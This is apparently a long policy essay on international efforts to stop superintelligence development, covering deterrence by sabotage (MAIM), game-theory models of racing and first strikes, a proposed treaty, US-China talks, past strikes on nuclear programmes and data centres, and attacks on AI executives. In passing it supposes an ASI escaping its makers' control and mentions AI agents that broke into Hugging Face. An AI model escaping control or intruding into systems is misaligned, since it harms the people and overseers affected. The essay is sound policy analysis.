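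Ordinary AI and dangerous AI use the same chips and much the same methods, and a state's safety depends on what its rivals think it is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project can expect sabotage if any rival considers the risk unacceptable. The most nervous government therefore determines how much risk is tolerated. Suppose five states watch a harmless project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

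Some states might attack without waiting for evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They argue that the race for ASI creates this danger and that MAIM would reduce it through inspections and agreed warnings. This is a fair defence of the inspections, but governments that have spent years preparing to attack each other's data centres would also find it easier to attack early.

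### A game between two states

A simple game shows how these premises depend on one another. State A can secretly start an ASI project or hold back, and state B watches A. If A holds back and B does not attack, both score 0. If A completes ASI, A scores 100 and B scores −100. If B disables the project, A scores −50 for the lost investment and the damage. If B attacks, it loses 30 points through retaliation and lost trade, whether or not the attack works.

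Let *d* be the chance that B detects the project in time, and *s* the chance that an attack disables it. If B attacks only after detecting a project, A's expected score from racing is:

100 × (1 − ds) − 50 × ds = 100 − 150ds

A scores 0 by holding back, so it does worse by racing when ds (the chance that B detects a project multiplied by the chance that an attack on it works) is greater than two-thirds. If attacks work 90 per cent of the time, B has to detect at least 74 per cent of projects to deter A. If attacks work less than two-thirds of the time, even perfect detection won't deter A.

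B's threat is credible in this game because a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 100 points is worth 90 points to B, far more than the 30 it would lose by attacking. If A could retaliate heavily enough to raise that loss above 90, B would do better to back down, and A would know it.

B could also strike first, without waiting for evidence. Let *p* be B's estimate of the chance that A is racing. B's expected scores are:

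Waiting: −p × [100(1 − ds) + 30d]

Striking first: −30 − 100p(1 − s)

Striking first is therefore better for B when:

p > 30 ÷ [100s(1 − d) + 30d]

The table shows the results when attacks work 90 per cent of the time.

| Chance that B detects a project | A's expected score from racing | B should strike first if it puts the chance that A is racing above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −28.3 | 91% |
| 80% | −8.0 | 71% |
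| 50% | 32.5 | 50% |
| 30% | 59.5 | 42% |
| 0% | 100.0 | 33% |

Poor detection makes racing more attractive to A and striking first more attractive to B. With 80 per cent detection, the standoff holds because A loses by racing and B has no reason to attack a state it expects to hold back.

With 50 per cent detection, there may be no stable outcome, as some critics of MAIM have argued. If an innocent A would lose 20 points on average from an unprovoked strike, A should race when B waits, but B should strike first when A races. A should then hold back, because racing would score −35, but if A holds back, B should wait, and the cycle begins again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with A racing half the time and B striking without evidence about 68 per cent of the time. If an innocent A would lose 45 points instead, A should race whatever B does, because holding back no longer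 protects it.

The critics' other objections also change the result. If half of all disabled projects recover and eventually produce ASI, a disabled project scores 0 on average instead of −50, and racing benefits A unless B is certain to detect and disable the project. The RAND objection has the same effect because, if it is right, A also loses nothing by trying and failing.

The danger of losing control has the opposite effect. Suppose a completed ASI has a probability *c* of causing a catastrophe that both states score at −1,000. Completing it is then worth 100 − 1,100*c* to A. If *c* is 5 per cent, this is 45 points, and racing is no longer worthwhile once *ds* exceeds 47 per cent, instead of 67 per cent. If *c* is above 9.1 per cent, A should hold back even if nobody threatens it.

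All these scores are invented, and real leaders would disagree about every one, but some results don't depend on the exact numbers. Better detection makes both racing and striking first less attractive, while better weapons discourage racing but make a first strike more tempting. In this game, a government that wanted MAIM to work should fund inspection before it funds sabotage.

### Force behind a treaty

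The essay in MIRI's series recommends earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, centres on limits of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

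The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, low enough to have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would weaken any fixed limit.

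Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost five years to reach the ban threshold. The chip limit therefore provides a wide margin for now.

Governments would combine company reports, supply-chain records, intelligence, electricity data and inspections to find the chips. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored sites. In the game, the treaty raises the chance of detection and lets an innocent state prove its innocence. If the chance of detection rose from 50 to 95 per cent, A's expected score from racing would drop from 32.5 to −28.3.

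In the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, force is mainly for use against countries that refuse to join. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They would first offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure, and then turn to export controls, visa bans and sanctions. Their outline of the agreement ends with "Disrupt ASI development if needed", which could mean anything from a cyberattack to an airstrike.

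Force would rarely be necessary against most countries. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a coalition that controlled the supply could stop a holdout from getting enough of them. If a holdout did get the chips, a joint threat from the United States and China would be much more credible than a threat from either against the other, because the target could not turn to a friendly superpower for protection.

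The treaty is weakest against violations by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. If one of them secretly trained an ASI, the other could no longer rely on the council and would have to decide for itself whether to sabotage the project. It would then be in the same position as under MAIM, except that it would have inspectors' reports instead of guesses. Hendrycks and Khoja would not object to this, since they see deterrence as a path to treaties with inspections. They disagree with MIRI mostly about which should come first. They think states will accept inspectors only when they already fear sabotage, whereas MIRI's researchers think that fear is too dangerous to rely on without an agreement.

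### Whether a treaty needs force at all

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a treaty might need little or no force. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, namely that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. If so, they argue, a race would be disastrous even for the country in the lead. Its rivals would have reason to attack before it finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it if its makers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end American democracy.

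Many writers treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their printed table makes sense only if the first number in each pair belongs to the player shown in the columns, which is not the usual order.)

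Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back then scores 10q on average, and racing scores 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when:

10q > 1 + q, or q > 1/9

A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. Inspectors only need to keep each side's confidence that the other is holding back above a fairly low level, not prove that nobody is cheating. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, the necessary confidence would rise to 50 per cent.

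The result depends entirely on leaders seeing ASI as a danger to themselves. If a president thought winning the race alone was worth 12 points, he would race even if he were certain the other side would hold back, and only a threat or a reward could stop him. Katzke and Futerman answer this objection under their own assumptions, which presidents may not share. On 29 September 2026 Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and he has since called the technology "almost completely good".

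Governments can also fear a rival more than they fear the technology. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A Chinese ASI would end in either Chinese domination or a loss of control. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build ASI, even though it accepts a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the attitude of the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test would accept no more than three chances in a million of igniting the atmosphere.

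Katzke and Futerman quote the airstrike passage from Yudkowsky's *TIME* article as an example of enforcement that may not be needed, and suggest that the prospect of conflict might be enough. Their argument still depends partly on force, because one of their three reasons for holding back is that rivals might attack. Leaders who felt safe from attack would have only the other two reasons, the fear of losing control of the AI and the fear of losing control of their own country. MAIM and *The Manhattan Trap* both rely on governments understanding how dangerous a race would be, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare the attacks and announce them, while Katzke and Futerman hope that nobody will have to.

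### What the United States and China have discussed

The public agenda between Washington and Beijing includes neither a treaty on ASI nor an agreed escalation ladder for sabotage. After talks failed earlier in 2024, the two governments agreed in November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos appeared.

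China and the US held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence" where China uses "AI". Trump prefers that term for all AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about artificial superintelligence.

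The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. An investor pointed out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it could be a stolen model, a break-in by AI agents or a market crash. The technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree which ones to pass on.

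Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement covers only how armed forces use AI, so either country could build ASI without breaking it.

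Meanwhile the two countries kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under MAIM, a government that announced such an aim would invite sabotage if its laboratories came close to ASI.

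The published statements do not limit training or provide for chip counts or inspectors. They also do not specify what either country would do if it thought the other was close to ASI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

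The incident channel could still prevent a war that nobody wanted. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could call Beijing and explain that it was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other of this. The two countries' preparations for sabotage would make such a claim even harder to believe, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The government making the call would probably have to hand over technical records within hours to be believed, and the two governments would need to agree beforehand on which records to share.

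## What past attacks on nuclear programmes and data centres achieved

People who propose sabotaging or bombing AI projects assume the damage would delay the projects. Nobody can check this directly, because no state has publicly attacked a data centre to stop the development of advanced AI. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Like AI projects, these programmes depend on scarce equipment and skills, and some governments badly want what they produce. The wars of 2026, in which Iran, Russia and Ukraine all hit commercial data centres, provide more recent evidence.

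### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Yudkowsky cites the raid as a precedent for strikes on data centres. For years many people thought it had worked, since France never rebuilt the reactor and Iraq never got a bomb.

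In *Revisiting Osirak*, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to show that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor and started one because of it. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new programme wasted much money and effort, but ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

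The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that after the attack, Saddam Hussein promised ten times the scientists and money, and that by 1987 work on the weapon itself had begun. It cites the raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

No estimate of the delay is convincing, because the delay depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Later research suggests that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq's suppliers would probably have cut off its fuel if they had caught it trying. In that case the raid created a larger danger than the fairly small one it removed. Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam might have found a way around both obstacles and had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.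 Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is stronger on what Iraq did after the raid than on what it would have done without it.

An American-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha again in 1991, during the war over Kuwait. According to *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative against such attacks, UN inspectors who arrived afterwards were surprised by how large the programme was and how close it had come to a bomb. The coalition had missed important sites because it didn't know about them. Inspectors found these sites and dismantled the programme, but only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

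### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. In April 2008 American intelligence officials said it had housed a nearly finished plutonium reactor, which Syria had built in secret with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared away the ruins and put up another building on the site. It did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor. Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* describes the programme as ultimately thwarted.

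The attack on Syria's reactor is the best case for bombing. Syria had one reactor, had needed foreign help to build it, and lacked a trained workforce like the one Iraq could expand tenfold. Backing down was also easy, because Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. President Bashar al-Assad therefore never had to give in publicly, which Schelling thought was the hardest part of obeying a demand.

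Even here, it is hard to say how long the effect would have lasted, because civil war broke out in Syria in 2011 and left the government with more urgent problems. Iraq had a secret programme four years after the Osirak raid, but most outsiders didn't know about it, so an observer in 1985 could have called that raid a complete success too.

### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks to bombing. The best-known example of sabotage by cyberattack is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged the spinning machines, called centrifuges, that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made it, though neither has officially said so.

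The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Stuxnet might have broken about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay to Iran's programme at 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka, however, argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that any setback was small and temporary, because IAEA inspection figures showed that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attacks. She also thought Iran might have benefited, because the attacks made it more careful.

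Barzashka's estimate is better supported, because it uses inspectors' figures that anyone can check, while the officials had a reason to defend the operation. But the figures don't show how fast Iran would have expanded without Stuxnet. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, it removed about two-thirds of them and accepted much closer inspection. After the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, Iran began to expand its programme again. The agreement removed more than ten times as many centrifuges as Stuxnet is thought to have broken, though sabotage and sanctions may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate.

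### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began twelve days of attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and armed forces. On 22 June the United States joined the attacks and bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". Official and independent estimates of the damage varied widely in the following weeks.

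| Source | Date | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked early assessment) | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | June 2025 | Several key sites destroyed, which would take years to rebuild |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Iran could enrich some uranium again within months |
| Institute for Science and International Security | June 2025 | Enrichment programme effectively destroyed, with a long recovery |
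| US Department of Defense | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Rebuilding an industry that can enrich uranium by the tonne takes years, while starting a few surviving centrifuges in another building may take months. According to the IAEA, Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, the inspectors could not locate all of it. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left the country.

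The attacks therefore destroyed a lot of equipment and left the outside world with little knowledge of what remained. Nobody will find out how quickly Iran would have recovered if left alone, because the United States and Israel attacked it again on 28 February 2026 and the war had still not ended that autumn. For the same reason, the 2025 estimates cannot be used to judge Iran's present capability.

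### What happens across many cases

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have studied when states attack nuclear programmes and whether the attacks work. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their statistical analysis found that states were more likely to do so when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, when the target's government was highly autocratic, or when the two countries' foreign policies were opposed.

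Fuhrmann and Kreps found no support for the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accepted severe consequences if they thought a particular rival's bomb would seriously threaten them. The attacks on Iran came long after the period they studied but fit the pattern well, since Iran and its attackers met all three conditions.

This finding seems to give MAIM only limited support. It suggests that frightened governments carry out their threats, but the study covers attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. A Chinese government deciding whether to bomb an American data centre, or the reverse, would face retaliation of a kind that almost no government in the data had to fear, so the lack of a deterrent effect in those cases is weak evidence about a strike on a nuclear power.

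*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, finds that bombing delayed the target's nuclear programme in some historical cases and had little effect in others. The evidence is thin whatever method one uses. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys more than a dozen attacks since 1941, but most took place during wars that had already begun for other reasons, so it is very hard to separate the effect of bombing a reactor from the effect of losing a war.

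The choice of targets also distorts the results. Governments attack when they think they can succeed, which makes bombing look more effective than it would be against an average target. They also attack the rivals that frighten them most, which are probably the most determined to rebuild, and this may make bombing look less effective. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that a precise attack may halt a programme for a time, but a country with advanced skills may respond by working harder and in secret, while the attacker feels safer than it is. That conclusion fits both Iraq and Syria.

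### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli attack on Iran, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. All three data centres belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computers to other organisations. Nearly 60 AWS services failed, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*.

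The disruption at first appeared local and limited, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report from that week. In it, Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame explained that Amazon designs its services to survive the loss of one data centre, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity.

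In April a second AWS zone in Bahrain failed and the whole Bahrain region went offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, counted more than 130 services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. AWS had restored only five in each place.

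Most customers were not offline for more than six months. AWS said most had moved to other regions before it declared the data lost, many by using backups. An AI developer that kept copies of its weights and could rent chips elsewhere would probably have recovered in much the same way, though it would have needed far more chips than a bank does.

Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centres in the Middle East during the Iran war, but it was unclear at the time whether Iran had aimed at Amazon (Tom's Hardware, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*, 2026). That spring, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies that they accused of helping the attacks on Iran. Iran also threatened Stargate, a data centre in Abu Dhabi intended for OpenAI (Tom's Hardware, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*). This is the nearest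 a government has publicly come to threatening a frontier AI project with force, but Iran was looking for American targets in a war, not trying to prevent ASI.

The attacks may have slowed AI in the Gulf more by frightening investors than by damaging machines. Officials had announced a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, which would cost at least $250 billion at the *Journal*'s estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI had still not signed its lease in September. But Amazon and Microsoft were going ahead with data centres in Saudi Arabia, and a company that gives up on the Gulf can send its chips to Texas. Moving the work to another country does little to address worries about ASI.

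### Data centres in Ukraine and Russia

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres in late September 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Russia hits Ukraine’s largest mobile provider, strikes data centres* (2026) reports that the campaign cut off about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv within a week. Russia's defence ministry said Ukraine's armed forces used the sites to get fast internet connections and to process intelligence and satellite images, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026) reports a less military description. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Russia was attacking ordinary life.

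Ukraine struck back on 8 October at Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia* quotes Zelensky as saying, "We always respond in kind." The strikes were also meant to disrupt military planning and communications, according to a Politico report summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. On the first day it was unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at the Yandex data centre or at a neighbouring factory that supplies the arms industry, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

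The table lists the main attacks that the operator or a defence ministry has described. It draws on Mediasat's *Russia damages another Kyiv data center, GigaCenter* (2026) and *Russian ballistic missiles destroy Datagroup’s Kyiv data center* (2026), UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026), and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

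| Date (2026) | Operator | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Datagroup | Ukraine | Damage, repairs begun |
| By 1 October | Parkovyi | Ukraine | Permanent closure, with customers' data moved to the EU |
| By 6 October | Omega Telecom | Ukraine | Closure, with connections returning through backup sites |
| 8, 9 and 11 October | Yandex (three sites) | Russia | Widespread outages, most services back within about a month |
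| 14 October | Sberbank | Russia | Company reported no effect on operations, users reported failures |
| 18 October | VKontakte | Russia | Company disclosed little |
| 18–19 October | Datagroup | Ukraine | Site destroyed beyond repair, services running from backup sites |
| 20 October | GigaCenter | Ukraine | Damage of undisclosed extent |
| 2 December | Not named | Ukraine | Damage of undisclosed extent |

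Several Ukrainian operators permanently lost a whole site, but Ukraine seems to have coped better than Russia. Ukraine's internet has many independent providers, and the country had stored important data in allied countries. Russia requires companies to store data within its borders, and a few companies dominate. Yandex, Sberbank and the owner of VKontakte have 12 large data centres between them, and Ukraine hit six in October, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The number hit was five according to other reports.

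Russians had trouble with banking, shopping and taxi apps, and some courts postponed hearings. Users of Yandex's taxi service as far away as Serbia complained. Yandex had practised for losing one data centre, but it lost three in four days.

Yandex still recovered faster than AWS. By 23 October it had restored access to 90.47 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data, the newspaper Vedomosti reported. By 10 November it had restored 97.16 per cent, and the other 2.84 per cent was lost for good, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). Customers who had turned on Yandex's backups lost nothing. Full repairs to the buildings could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), which put the sites hit at about 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre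 capacity. Western sanctions make replacement parts slower and more expensive to obtain.

### What the strikes did to Russian AI

The Yandex sites housed the three supercomputers that train the company's AI models, so these strikes are the closest there is to a test of how bombing affects AI development. A week after the first strike, four computing specialists thought the machines had probably suffered serious damage and replacing their chips could take years (Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026)). Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told the Associated Press that Russia was now far behind in the AI race.

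On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers had survived, and that it had moved them to safer places and would keep using them to train language models (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex has an interest in saying so, and no independent inspector has confirmed it, but the specialists had not seen the machines either. LB.ua also credited the strikes with quietening pro-Russian bot networks, but UA.News reports that independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation.

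Even the destruction of all three supercomputers would have been little evidence about frontier AI. The most powerful of them ranked 19th in the world before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and 101st by June 2026, according to the Russian site ServerNews. Together the three peak at about 70 petaflops, equivalent to roughly 3,600 of the Nvidia A100 chips they use, or about 1,200 H100s for AI training. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need about eight months to train a model just large enough to fall under the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

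The Russian government's response may be more relevant. Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for Russian information services and hand it over within 24 hours if told to. The strikes had hit sites with about 11 per cent of national capacity, so the reserve could replace most of such a loss without new building. But industry sources think customers already use nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud resources, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026), so the state would often have to take computers away from existing customers.

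### How much delay to expect from an attack on AI

A data centre may take a year to rebuild without delaying its owner's AI project by a year. Suppose an attack removes a share *s* of the compute that a developer can use, and replacing it takes *T* months. If the developer can continue on the remaining chips, and the project would have lasted longer than the repairs, then:

Delay ≈ s × T

With the Russian figures, this gives 0.11 × 6 = 0.66 months, or about 20 days. A developer that lost one of five equal sites for 18 months would fall 3.6 months behind, and a developer with only one site would fall behind by the full 18 months. The formula underestimates the delay if the remaining sites can't work together on one training run or if the latest saved copy was destroyed with the building, and overestimates it if the developer can rent or requisition more chips.

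Progress in training methods shortens the delay further. Suppose a developer loses its only site just before a six-month training run and needs a year to rebuild. If researchers elsewhere meanwhile cut the compute needed to a third, roughly the yearly improvement Epoch AI has estimated for language models, the run will take two months. It will finish in month 14 instead of month 6, so losing the data centre for a year delays the run's completion by eight months.

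The next table compares nuclear programmes with frontier AI. The last column shows how each difference changes the delay to expect from an attack.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons programme | Frontier AI | Expected delay for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reactors are hard to hide, enrichment plants can go underground | The largest data centres are easy to see, but not what they are running | Longer at first, shorter once the work spreads out |
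| Number of sites | Usually a few specialised ones | Many large data centres, and millions of chips in smaller ones | Shorter |
| Time to rebuild | Often years | Months to a couple of years if chips are available | Shorter, unless someone cuts off the chips |
| Knowledge | Survives, but few people have it | Survives, and much of it is public | Shorter |
| Finished product | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which the owner can hide but not copy | Weights, which the owner can copy within hours | Much shorter |
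| Civilian dependence | Usually low | High, because banks, shops and public services share the machines | Unclear |

The main reason an attack on data centres might achieve more is that chips are hard to replace. Iran could make its own centrifuges, whereas hardly any country can make advanced AI chips. A state that lost its chips and could not buy more would be in a position like Syria's after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007, and the delay might last for years. That would require control over the supply of chips as well as a successful attack. Such control would be hardest to impose on the United States and China, although China still depends heavily on foreign technology for its best chips.

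An attack before training has finished leaves the builder with an incomplete model, which still needs a large number of chips to complete. Once training has finished, the attackers would have to worry about surviving copies of the weights, much as the attackers of Iran in June 2025 had to worry about a few hundred kilograms of missing uranium.

Civilian dependence on data centres could help or hinder an attempt to stop AI training by force. Governments may hesitate to strike a data centre that runs a country's banks, and the training may be over by the time they overcome their doubts. But if they do strike, a company that has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model on the remaining machines may postpone the model. A government determined to build ASI could instead take computers from shops and banks under a decree like Putin's, leaving civilians to bear nearly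 the whole loss.

An attack also affects where the builder puts its next site and how openly it works. Iraq's later programme was secret, and Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors. Emirati officials have discussed putting data centres underground, and Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. An AI developer that had lost one large data centre would have good reason to divide its chips among smaller ones in several countries. The project would then be harder for rivals to detect, and any later attack would have to hit sites in countries that had done nothing wrong.

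## Private violence against AI developers and data centres

Even drones and ballistic missiles have rarely put a data-centre company out of action for long. Private attackers have much weaker weapons, so to slow AI they would have to frighten the people who build it or win over the public. Two attacks in April 2026 and dozens of threats since then give some indication of how developers and the public might respond, as does a large body of research on earlier political violence.

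### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis city council, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson supported the project, but some residents opposed it because of its water use, electricity use and pollution. Police called the attack targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation, but there was no arrest on record in late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). The note is the only public evidence of a motive, and it doesn't show whether the attacker objected to AI or only to a large building nearby.

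Early on 10 April, a firebomb set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he threw the firebomb, then went to the headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes a passage from the court filings in which the writer speaks of "our impending extinction".

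Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney called the attack an attempt on Altman's life. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder and could bring a sentence of 19 years to life, according to HNGN's *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device* (2026). The two federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered destructive device. The defendant pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), and has also pleaded not guilty to the federal charges.

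The defence mainly disputes what Moreno-Gama intended and how ill he was. His public defender accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder, life exposure case", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. She says he had acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that in July the defence was not pursuing this. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No verdict had been reported by early December, so the allegations remain unproven.

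McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, classes both attacks as terrorism. The study defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to intimidate a wider public for a political purpose. McCabe found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that in June San Francisco police were looking for a young woman who might have helped Moreno-Gama.

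### Threats and vandalism

Most other incidents have been threats. CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports about data centres from the year to October 2026. About 70 described alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks, according to Ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. The rest included reports of street protests and requests for extra patrols. UDN reports that the threats rarely led to violence but took up hundreds of hours of police time.

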